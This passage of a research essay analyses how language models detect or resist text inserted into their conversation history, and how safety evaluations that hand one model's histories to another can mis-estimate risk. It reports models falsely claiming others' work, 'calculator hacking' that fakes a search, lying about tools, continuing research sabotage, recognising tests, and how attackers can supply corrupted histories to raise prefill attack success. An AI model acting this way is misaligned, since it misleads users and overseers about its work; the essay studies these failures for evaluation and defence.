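Detection means the model answers "not me" when a follow-up question asks whether someone inserted any of its earlier text. The model had to answer without reasoning first. Resistance means its final choice goes against the inserted text, whether or not it noticed anything odd. The table shows Opus 4.5's results when the inserted text opposed its preference.

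| Place of the inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Past turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus never disowned text that was really its own, a false-positive rate of 0%. Wang and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in a balanced accuracy:

$$\tfrac12\big(\Pr[\text{“not me”}\mid\text{inserted}]+\Pr[\text{“me”}\mid\text{own}]\big).$$

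Opus scored 55–68% depending on the place, compared with 50% for guessing. It missed most insertions but never disowned a turn it had written. When Opus denies writing a turn, that is therefore strong evidence of an insertion, but its claim to have written one is very weak evidence that it did. Someone who thought that half of a set of past turns were inserted should still estimate that about 48% of the turns Opus claimed were inserted.

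Opus resisted the altered reasoning in 48.6% of cases, and in about half of those it did not detect the alteration. Across all the models, places and directions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. When Opus departed from the inserted text, it often treated that text as its own first thought. After an inserted turn that praised manicured lawns, it chose a wildflower garden and explained that "my first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued".

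Detection varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 89% of altered reasoning and 66% of altered openings, with few false alarms, while four of the eight models caught almost no alterations. Detection also depended on how the model was asked. Opus was less accurate everywhere when the question didn't mention prefill attacks. Letting it reason before answering, or explaining to it how prefills work, raised its balanced accuracy on past turns from near chance to around 70%. With the most effective wording, it detected 95% of altered reasoning. The 9–35% range is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of Opus's ability.

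Opus 4.5 is now about a year old. Because later Claude models reject prefills, outside researchers can repeat only the past-turn version on them.

### Style and preference

To find out what the models were noticing, Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its argument. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If rephrasing had a similar effect on Opus's 9% detection rate for past turns, the rate would rise to roughly 30%, which is probably a better estimate than 9% for a real switch between models. Rephrasing had almost no consistent effect on resistance.

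The direction of the argument, by contrast, affected resistance much more than detection. Text that opposed Opus's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32 compared with text that supported it, but the odds of detection by only 1.7. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception on detection, where rephrasing made no difference and an unusual opinion multiplied the odds by 3.7.

Other experiments gave similar results. When Opus saw five of its own ordinary answers before writing the text to be inserted, its detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%, while its resistance fell by less. Opus also resisted more often on questions where its preference was more consistent, but its detection rate stayed about the same.

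Some models that had seemed unable to detect inserted text did detect it when its style was changed drastically. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of insertions rewritten in capital letters but 96% of those rewritten in babyish internet slang. DeepSeek V3 still missed more than 90% of the slang insertions. For several models, then, a low detection rate means only that the inserted text resembled their own writing.

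The reasons Opus gave for its verdicts suggest that it sometimes detects an inserted answer after it has already resisted it. In half of the past-turn cases that it detected when allowed to reason, Opus cited a contradiction between the inserted answer and its own later one. That contradiction exists only because Opus had already given a different answer. In a real handoff, such a cue would come too late to help the model resist, though it could still lead the model to report the earlier turn.

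Wang and colleagues then used 331 questions about ethics and topics such as power-seeking and deception, again keeping only those a model answered consistently. Opus's resistance to altered reasoning rose to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. It either objected to the question as leading or described the inserted answer as its own mistake, and almost never said that someone else had written the text.

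This suggests that a strong disposition in the weights can override a short contrary context even when the model treats that context as its own. In the Bayesian sum for many-shot prompts, this disposition corresponds to low prior odds of the behaviour. Recognising a turn as foreign would instead make that turn weaker evidence. If resistance comes mostly from the prior, it should weaken as bad turns accumulate, because each one still counts as evidence. The preference test can't confirm this because it used only one insertion per conversation. Many of the ethics questions were also very easy, such as whether it is acceptable to wake a niece for school, so 86.8% may overstate how firmly Opus would hold its values in hard cases.

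### Longer histories and misleading clues

In the single-step misconduct test, the researchers asked each model afterwards whether it had produced the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. Those answers were correct, since Opus had written none of the transcripts, but the test had no false-positive control, which would have required transcripts of serious misconduct by Opus itself. Opus might have denied writing those just as often, because the conduct was bad.

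Results for Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, show that this concern is realistic. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, it disowned nearly all of the histories under some conditions, including most of its own successful ones. If the researchers had shown it only other models' work, it would have seemed excellent at recognising histories that were not its own.

The SWE-bench histories were part of a larger comparison that used 17,835 harmless transcripts of programming, other agent tasks and ordinary chats. No model recognised its own work reliably in every setting. With the basic wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on programming and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% on programming and 74% on chats. With a prompt to reason first, Opus's accuracy on programming fell from 80% to 52%, although reasoning had helped it in the preference test.

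For the Claude models, these scores exclude histories written by other Claude models, which the researchers considered too similar for a fair test. The scores therefore don't cover Anthropic's fallback, where the second model has the harder task of distinguishing another Claude model's turns from its own.

Some models also showed a success bias, claiming work as their own more readily when it had succeeded than when it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had passed its tests, said it had written the fix and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which models showed no consistent self-recognition and picked the answer they thought best. The bias could be harmful after a handoff, because a model might mistake another model's competent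 sabotage for its own work.

When the researchers reloaded saved conversations, a bug in the testing program Inspect sometimes added formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. The tags didn't show in Inspect's transcript viewer, but the tested models could see them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. On chat transcripts, it answered "not me" 34% of the time with the tags and 10% without them, so the bug accounted for most of its apparent awareness in that set.

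### What models know and don't mention

Different models normally produce different conversation histories, which makes their scores hard to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, in versions where one assistant turn was either the original or a replacement from another source. The models rated from 0 to 100 how likely this turn was to come from a different source than the other assistant turns.

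The measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen replaced turn gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen original one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.80. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, which means it tended to rate the replaced turns as less suspicious than the originals.

This task is easier than the one a model faces in many switches, because the other turns showed how the original author wrote. When one model has written the whole history and another takes over, no turn stands out, and the new model can compare the text only with its own writing.

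The researchers also asked the models only to continue the conversations. All 14 mentioned possible tampering in fewer than 1% of their replies. In one conversation about local crime, the earlier assistant turns were short and casual, and the replacement turn was a long formal list. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance that this turn was not its own at 85%. When told only to continue, it did not mention tampering and wrote another long, formatted list in the same style.

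Counts of unprompted remarks are therefore a poor measure of awareness. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's 2.2% in UK AISI's sabotage test isn't comparable with Opus 4.5's 88%. The first figure counts spontaneous comments about being tested, while the second comes from asking the model directly who wrote the messages. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues on the same research, describes the ability as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

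Research on models' predictions suggests why recognition can remain unspoken. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain a model is about the next token, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is low when the model strongly expects a particular token. They had five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts from all five, and each model was most certain when reading its own. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also nearly absent in a base model, so it seems to come from later training. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites a similar finding, in which the chat version of a small Llama model recognised its own writing across several tasks and the base version did poorly.

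Reporting a prefill seems to depend on a different process. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to choose a food and prefilled its answer with "haggis". When asked, the model correctly reported the prefill. The researchers then replaced its stored calculations for the user's question with those from a question specifically about haggis, and the model stopped reporting the prefill. This happened even when they made the swap after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model apparently compares the answer with the one the question had prepared it to give, and does so only when it has to give a verdict. Changing only the internal signals for surprise and uncertainty did not affect the verdict.

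A model could therefore respond differently to text it didn't write without being able to report it, which would fit the gap between resistance and detection. But G. and Lindsey measured certainty, not resistance. They used older models and simple prompts, and they don't know how the effect works in agent tasks that mix a model's own text with files and tool results.

### Recognition that depends on harm

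Results from smaller open-weight models show what can go wrong without harmless questions. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, used prefills to get harmful answers from ten models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They then asked each model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" On average, the models said they had meant 25.3% of the answers where the prefill had changed whether they refused.

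Some models also disown many of their normal answers, so the other 75% may not reflect good awareness. Nguyen and colleagues therefore took the share of normal answers that each model claimed and subtracted the share of prefilled answers that it claimed. The difference reached 74 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and was small or negative for the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

Much of this recognition depended on the models' tendency to refuse. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from six models by abliteration, the difference fell to within 6 points of zero in all of them. Removing a random direction also reduced it in some models, so refusal may not be the only cause. With harmless prefills, the difference disappeared in the Qwen models but remained in two Gemma models. The Qwen models had apparently been rejecting harmful content rather than recognising that the text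 was not theirs, a confusion the preference test was designed to avoid.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, three of the Qwen models almost always answered no, whether the response was prefilled or normal. This helps explain why they found weaker awareness than Wang and colleagues did in Claude models. The two studies used different models, inserted text and questions, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

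### A flattering test and a useful defence

A continuation evaluation is meant to show what a model would do after starting misconduct itself. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of the inserted histories, continues the misconduct with probability $c_r$ when it recognises the insertion, and continues with probability $c_u$ when it doesn't. The test then measures

$$c=a\,c_r+(1-a)\,c_u.$$

After its own misconduct, the model has no insertion to recognise, so its true rate should be closer to $c_u$. If a hypothetical model recognised 88% of the inserted histories and never continued the misconduct in those, but continued it in a quarter of the rest, the measured rate would be 3%, while the rate after the model's own misconduct would be about 25%. A low continuation rate in the sabotage tests could understate the true rate in the same way.

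The preference results are evidence against such an extreme case. Detection and resistance were nearly unrelated, and on the ethics questions Opus usually resisted text that it took to be its own. A model that corrects what it believes is its own mistake shows the behaviour the testers hope to find. But those were single questions, and Opus disowned the long misconduct transcripts far more often. Comparing its continuation rates on the transcripts it disowned with those on the transcripts it claimed would show how much awareness affects the result.

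Noticing that earlier turns are not its own could also make a model look worse than it is, as could suspecting a test. G. and Lindsey argue more generally that a prefilled model is in an unfamiliar state, so it may behave differently than it naturally would.

In a real handoff, a model would be right to conclude that it didn't write the earlier turns, and noticing this could protect it. A model that knows the earlier work isn't its own has less reason to stay consistent with it, or to defer to it as Claude Opus 4 apparently deferred to its own earlier actions. G. and Lindsey suggest that developers could use a model's internal signal that text is foreign to defend against prefill attacks.

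One experiment supports the idea that a warning can help. When a system prompt told Opus 4.5 that some of its earlier text might be inserted, its resistance to opposing text rose by 17 to 45 points and its detection by 24 to 28 points. Some of the added resistance may have come from another instruction in the prompt, which told Opus not to let foreign text steer it. The warning also made Opus depart from its earlier answer more often in past-turn conversations that nobody had altered, 12% of the time compared with 1% without the warning. After an ordinary switch between models, similar caution might lead a model to discard good work.

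Training models to recognise prefills could make them more vulnerable to prefill attacks. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models to disown harmful prefilled answers and claim normal ones. This improved recognition in all the models with 8 billion parameters or more, but not when the researchers asked about tampering instead of intention. The training also made prefill attacks more successful on most models, by as much as 28.6 percentage points on Gemma-3-27B.

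## Safety tests that use conversations from other models

A company can test its next model on conversations that people had with the previous one. In December 2025, Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI described such tests, calling them production evaluations. OpenAI has since tried a larger version, called deployment simulation, on several GPT-5 releases. The new model usually continues from turns that an older model wrote, but OpenAI wants to predict how the new model will behave when it handles whole conversations itself.

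### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, picked user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations. They kept each conversation up to and including that message and had a model that had not yet been released write the next reply. A grader model checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

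The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying details and left out business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation correctly predicted whether the real rate of a type of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. An older OpenAI test, built from real prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. The simulation's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000 replies, the forecast would be 15 or about 7.

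For GPT-5.4, however, simply assuming that it would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall and took much less work. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 where the rate changed substantially. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues improved their software after GPT-5.4 came out, so they made these forecasts after the release, but they finalised them before looking at the real rates.

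### How much the older model's turns matter

The method uses $R_{A\to B}$, the new model's unsafe rate when it continues the old model's conversations, to estimate $R_{B\to B}$, its unsafe rate when it continues its own. To compare the two rates, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own, using the same software each time. The rates differed by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. Most of the largest forecasting errors occurred instead because the test software didn't behave quite like the real product.

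This is reassuring for anyone who wants to reuse old conversations, and it partly answers Anthropic's concern that one model's transcripts differ from what a new model would normally encounter. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and a random sample includes conversations cut at the user's first message, where the new model has no earlier assistant text to continue from.

An average over ordinary conversations can hide a large effect on a few of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model replies unsafely 0.01% of the time after a clean history and 1% of the time after a corrupted one, in which the assistant has already misbehaved. If one history in a thousand is corrupted, the overall rate is about 0.011%. Corrupted histories make an unsafe reply a hundred times more likely but raise the overall rate by only a tenth, so a tester who looked only at that rate would probably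 miss the effect.

A bigger gap between the old and new models makes the forecasts less accurate. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assistant turns in 2023 and 2024. Five recent OpenAI models wrote new final replies. The predicted rates were off by a factor of roughly three on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agent work. The users, their requests and the author model had all changed since WildChat, so the experiment can't show how much of the error comes from the old assistant turns.

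Still, WildChat conversations did reveal some of the new models' own habits. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, which did it about as often when continuing these old conversations as in real use. A trained disposition can evidently appear in a conversation that another model began.

### Two opposite mistakes

A test in which a model writes every turn suits a product where it works alone, but its results can be badly wrong for a product where models hand off conversations to each other. In the trading fund, models that were almost equally steady alone behaved very differently when they continued a weaker model's conversation. Running the test more times doesn't help much, because a well-behaved model seldom gets itself into the situation that needs testing.

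A model tested only on other models' conversations may behave differently than it would when continuing its own. The earlier assistant may have behaved better than the tested model would have, which makes the tested model's next step easier, or it may have behaved worse. The tested model may also notice that it didn't write the earlier turns. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes a similar point about tests in which a model judges ready-made answers. If those answers differ from what the model would write, its risk on the test can differ from its risk in use.

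Tests that use a foreign history can also miss problems that a model creates gradually. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage unhealthy emotional dependence in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 32.1. Such dependence might well grow over many of the model's own turns, and a single reply to another model's conversation wouldn't show that. But this can't explain the whole gap, which is roughly threefold, because switching histories changed no category by more than a factor of about 2.5. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

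### Why reweighting histories rarely works

Statisticians have a standard correction for a sample from the wrong source, called importance weighting. Each history that model A wrote counts in proportion to how much more likely model B would have been to write it:

$$R_{B\to B}=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim A}\big[w(h)\,\Pr_{y\sim\pi_B(\cdot\mid h)}(y\text{ is unsafe})\big],\qquad w(h)=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_B(h_t\mid h_{<t})}{\pi_A(h_t\mid h_{<t})}.$$

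The product includes only the assistant's tokens. The probabilities of the user's words cancel out if users respond to a given text the same way whichever model wrote it.

In theory the correction is exact, as long as A could have written anything that B might write. In practice the weights get out of hand. If B's probability for each token is on average 1.05 times A's, then after 500 tokens, or a few paragraphs, the weight is

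$$1.05^{500}\approx 4\times10^{10}.$$

A single history that reads slightly more like B's writing would count as much as 40 billion histories with a weight of one, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on what B did after that history.

Another calculation shows how quickly the useful data disappear. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Then $n$ weighted histories of $T$ tokens are worth only about

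$$n\,e^{-\sigma^2T}$$

unweighted ones. With 500 tokens and a $\sigma$ of 0.1, 1.3 million conversations are worth about 8,800. With a $\sigma$ of 0.2, they are worth less than one.

Reweighting might still work for very short histories or for two nearly identical checkpoints. It can't supply histories that A never produced, and it requires both models' token probabilities, which an outside tester may not be able to get.

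A coarser correction is more practical. The tester sorts histories into a few groups, measures the unsafe rate in each and weights it by how common the group is in real use. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest including extra conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the oversampling. OpenAI doesn't expect its current method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

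### Estimating the risk of a whole pipeline

The simplest version has two groups of histories, corrupted and clean. Let $a$ be the share of inherited histories that are already corrupted, $c$ the chance that the continuing model carries on the misconduct, and $s$ the chance that it starts misconduct after a clean history. The unsafe rate of the whole pipeline is

$$a\,c+(1-a)\,s.$$

For illustration, if $a$ is 2%, $c$ is 7% and $s$ is 0.1%, the unsafe rate is about 0.24%. The 7% matches Claude Mythos Preview's rate of continuing research sabotage, and the values of $a$ and $s$ are invented.

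With these values, a test of the second model alone would give an unsafe rate of 0.1%, less than half the pipeline's rate. A test that used only corrupted histories would give 7%, about 30 times too high. Corrupted histories make up 2% of all histories but lead to about 59% of the unsafe results, so a small error in $a$ has a large effect on the estimated pipeline rate.

The models' own behaviour could produce a value of $a$ like this one. In a long chain of handoffs, suppose that each agent corrupts a clean history with probability $s$ and repairs a corrupted one with probability $r$. The share of corrupted histories eventually settles at

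$$a^*=\frac{s}{s+r}.$$

If $s$ is 0.1% and $r$ is 5%, the result is about 2%. Raising $r$ to 50% would reduce it to about 0.2%, even if agents started misconduct just as often. A test that records only whether a model continues the misconduct can't measure $r$.

An attacker can push $a$ towards 1 by supplying a history in which the assistant has already complied, whether written by the attacker or obtained from the weakest model in the menu. The unsafe rate then approaches $c$, and at 7% per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 52% of the time. The attacker can also raise $c$ by choosing the history that works best. Even without an attacker, a fallback triggered by a safety classifier passes on unusually risky conversations. A company therefore needs a separate value of $a$ for each route by which histories reach a model. Its average for ordinary use is a poor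 guide to how well the system would withstand an attack.

### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can find out why a model behaves differently after a handoff by comparing three histories with the same task and user messages. In the first, the tested model writes the earlier assistant turns and behaves well. In the second, a different model writes them and behaves well, and in the third, that other model misbehaves. Comparing the first two shows the effect of taking over from another model, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the misconduct.

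Conversations in which the tested model itself committed serious sabotage are scarce, but large companies should have many in which it committed minor misconduct. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in about 207 of every 100,000 replies, so the roughly 700,000 conversations in OpenAI's sample would include around 1,400 cases. OpenAI could cut these conversations just after the lie to see whether GPT-5.4 admits it, then give the same conversations to another model.

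Exact matching is difficult because users react to what the assistant says. If one model refuses a request and another agrees, the same next message won't suit both conversations. One solution is to change a single fact in a conversation and keep the rest fixed.

*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) tests everyday safety using conversations from other models. The test used 60 conversations in which an ordinary request was dangerous because of something the user had said earlier. In one, the user wants to park in a garage with a clearance of 2.10 metres. The vehicle is 2.26 metres high in one version and 2.00 metres in the other, while the final request, the pictures and the earlier assistant replies are identical. Four models answered both versions three times, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each reply supported the user's plan.

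| Model | Supported the plan when it was risky | Supported the plan when the risk was gone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

Opus 5.5 scored clearly best on the risky versions, but it also failed to support the plan in about 27% of cases where the risk had been removed. The test needs these safe versions because a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score on the risky ones. All four models used the edited fact, since their support rose by 64 to 72 percentage points when the risk was removed. The rise was almost as large in the 30 pairs where the earlier assistant replies were neutral acknowledgements, so the content of those replies doesn't explain it.

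Deng and colleagues edited the user's words, so their results don't show how models respond to misconduct by an earlier model in the conversation. A test of that would have to edit an assistant turn. For example, an earlier agent might honestly report a failed software test in one version and claim that it passed in the other, with the same files and final request in both. The tester could then see whether the next model checks the result and tells the user what it finds.

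A test of this kind should measure separately how often the model continues the misconduct, corrects the damage and discloses it. In the single-step misconduct test, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually stopped but often said nothing about what had gone wrong, which a single pass rate would not show. The tester should also count how often the model undoes good work when given clean histories.

### Checking that the histories are realistic

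Using real conversations can make a safety test harder for a model to recognise. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the examples from traditional tests. But GPT-5.2 produced the simulated conversations by continuing its own histories, so the result doesn't show that a model would fail to notice another model's turns.

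Agent histories are harder to replay because the new model may run a command that the old one never ran. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the company's programming agent, Codex. They gave another copy of GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

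A tester could check invented sabotage histories in the same way. If a judge model can easily tell an invented history from a real one, the tested model may be able to as well. For tests with inserted turns, Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model detects the insertion separately from how often it resists the inserted text. A tester could also check the raw text that the model receives for stray formatting tags, which gave away some of Wang and colleagues' histories.

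The realism of tests also matters when interpreting the newest results. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests more often than earlier models did. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" either way about the model's alignment, Transformer reported.

### What companies report and what more would cost

OpenAI now uses deployment simulation in its release reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison covers realistic work on a large scale, but the total number of flags doesn't separate misconduct that a model began from misconduct it continued from the history. The comparison is also uneven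 if Sol wrote the histories, because Sol was then continuing its own work while Astra was taking over from another model.

The same report includes a test built from real conversations that earlier OpenAI models had handled badly. OpenAI runs it without outside safeguards such as classifiers, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. For a handoff, it would help to have results both without the safeguards, to see what the continuing model does, and with them, to see what reaches the user. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests, an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers, so the tested model responds to a history it helped write.

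Anthropic reports prefill susceptibility separately. Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment but became slightly more susceptible to prefills. A company that tracked only general behaviour would have missed this. But the measure doesn't give the risk of falling back from a particular model to Sonnet, because the inserted turns come from an auditing model rather than the model Sonnet would replace.

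A full grid of author and continuing models would fill these gaps, though at a cost. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent histories for each. To distinguish a continuation rate of 7% from one of 3%, that is about 460. A grid of nine models has 81 pairings, counting each model with itself, and would need about 37,000 runs on corrupted histories. Clean histories are far more expensive to test because misconduct after them is so rare. Distinguishing 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500 histories per pairing, or 1.9 million for the grid.

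That is a lot of computing, but OpenAI has already analysed 1.3 million conversations for its simulations. The company says the method mainly needs a one-time investment in software, after which it can reuse conversations and graders. Testers might be able to skip some pairings by using the switch study's two numbers per model, but relying on these numbers would be risky until someone has checked that they work for safety, because the pairings they predict wrongly could be the dangerous ones.

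Outside testers can do part of this work with public data. Sheahan and Carroll gave the same 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four companies, so every model continued conversations that the same older models had begun. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, their ranking was almost identical to Petri's. The researchers suggest that both rankings may largely reflect general quality, so a model that ranks well in either could still be weak at handoffs. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations also had only one or two user turns, which makes them a poor substitute for long agent histories.

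A company can start with the handoffs its product makes, and doesn't need to test the whole grid before release. The fallback rules for Claude's apps allow nine pairings of a first and second model. With 460 corrupted histories per pairing, Anthropic could test all nine in about 4,100 runs.
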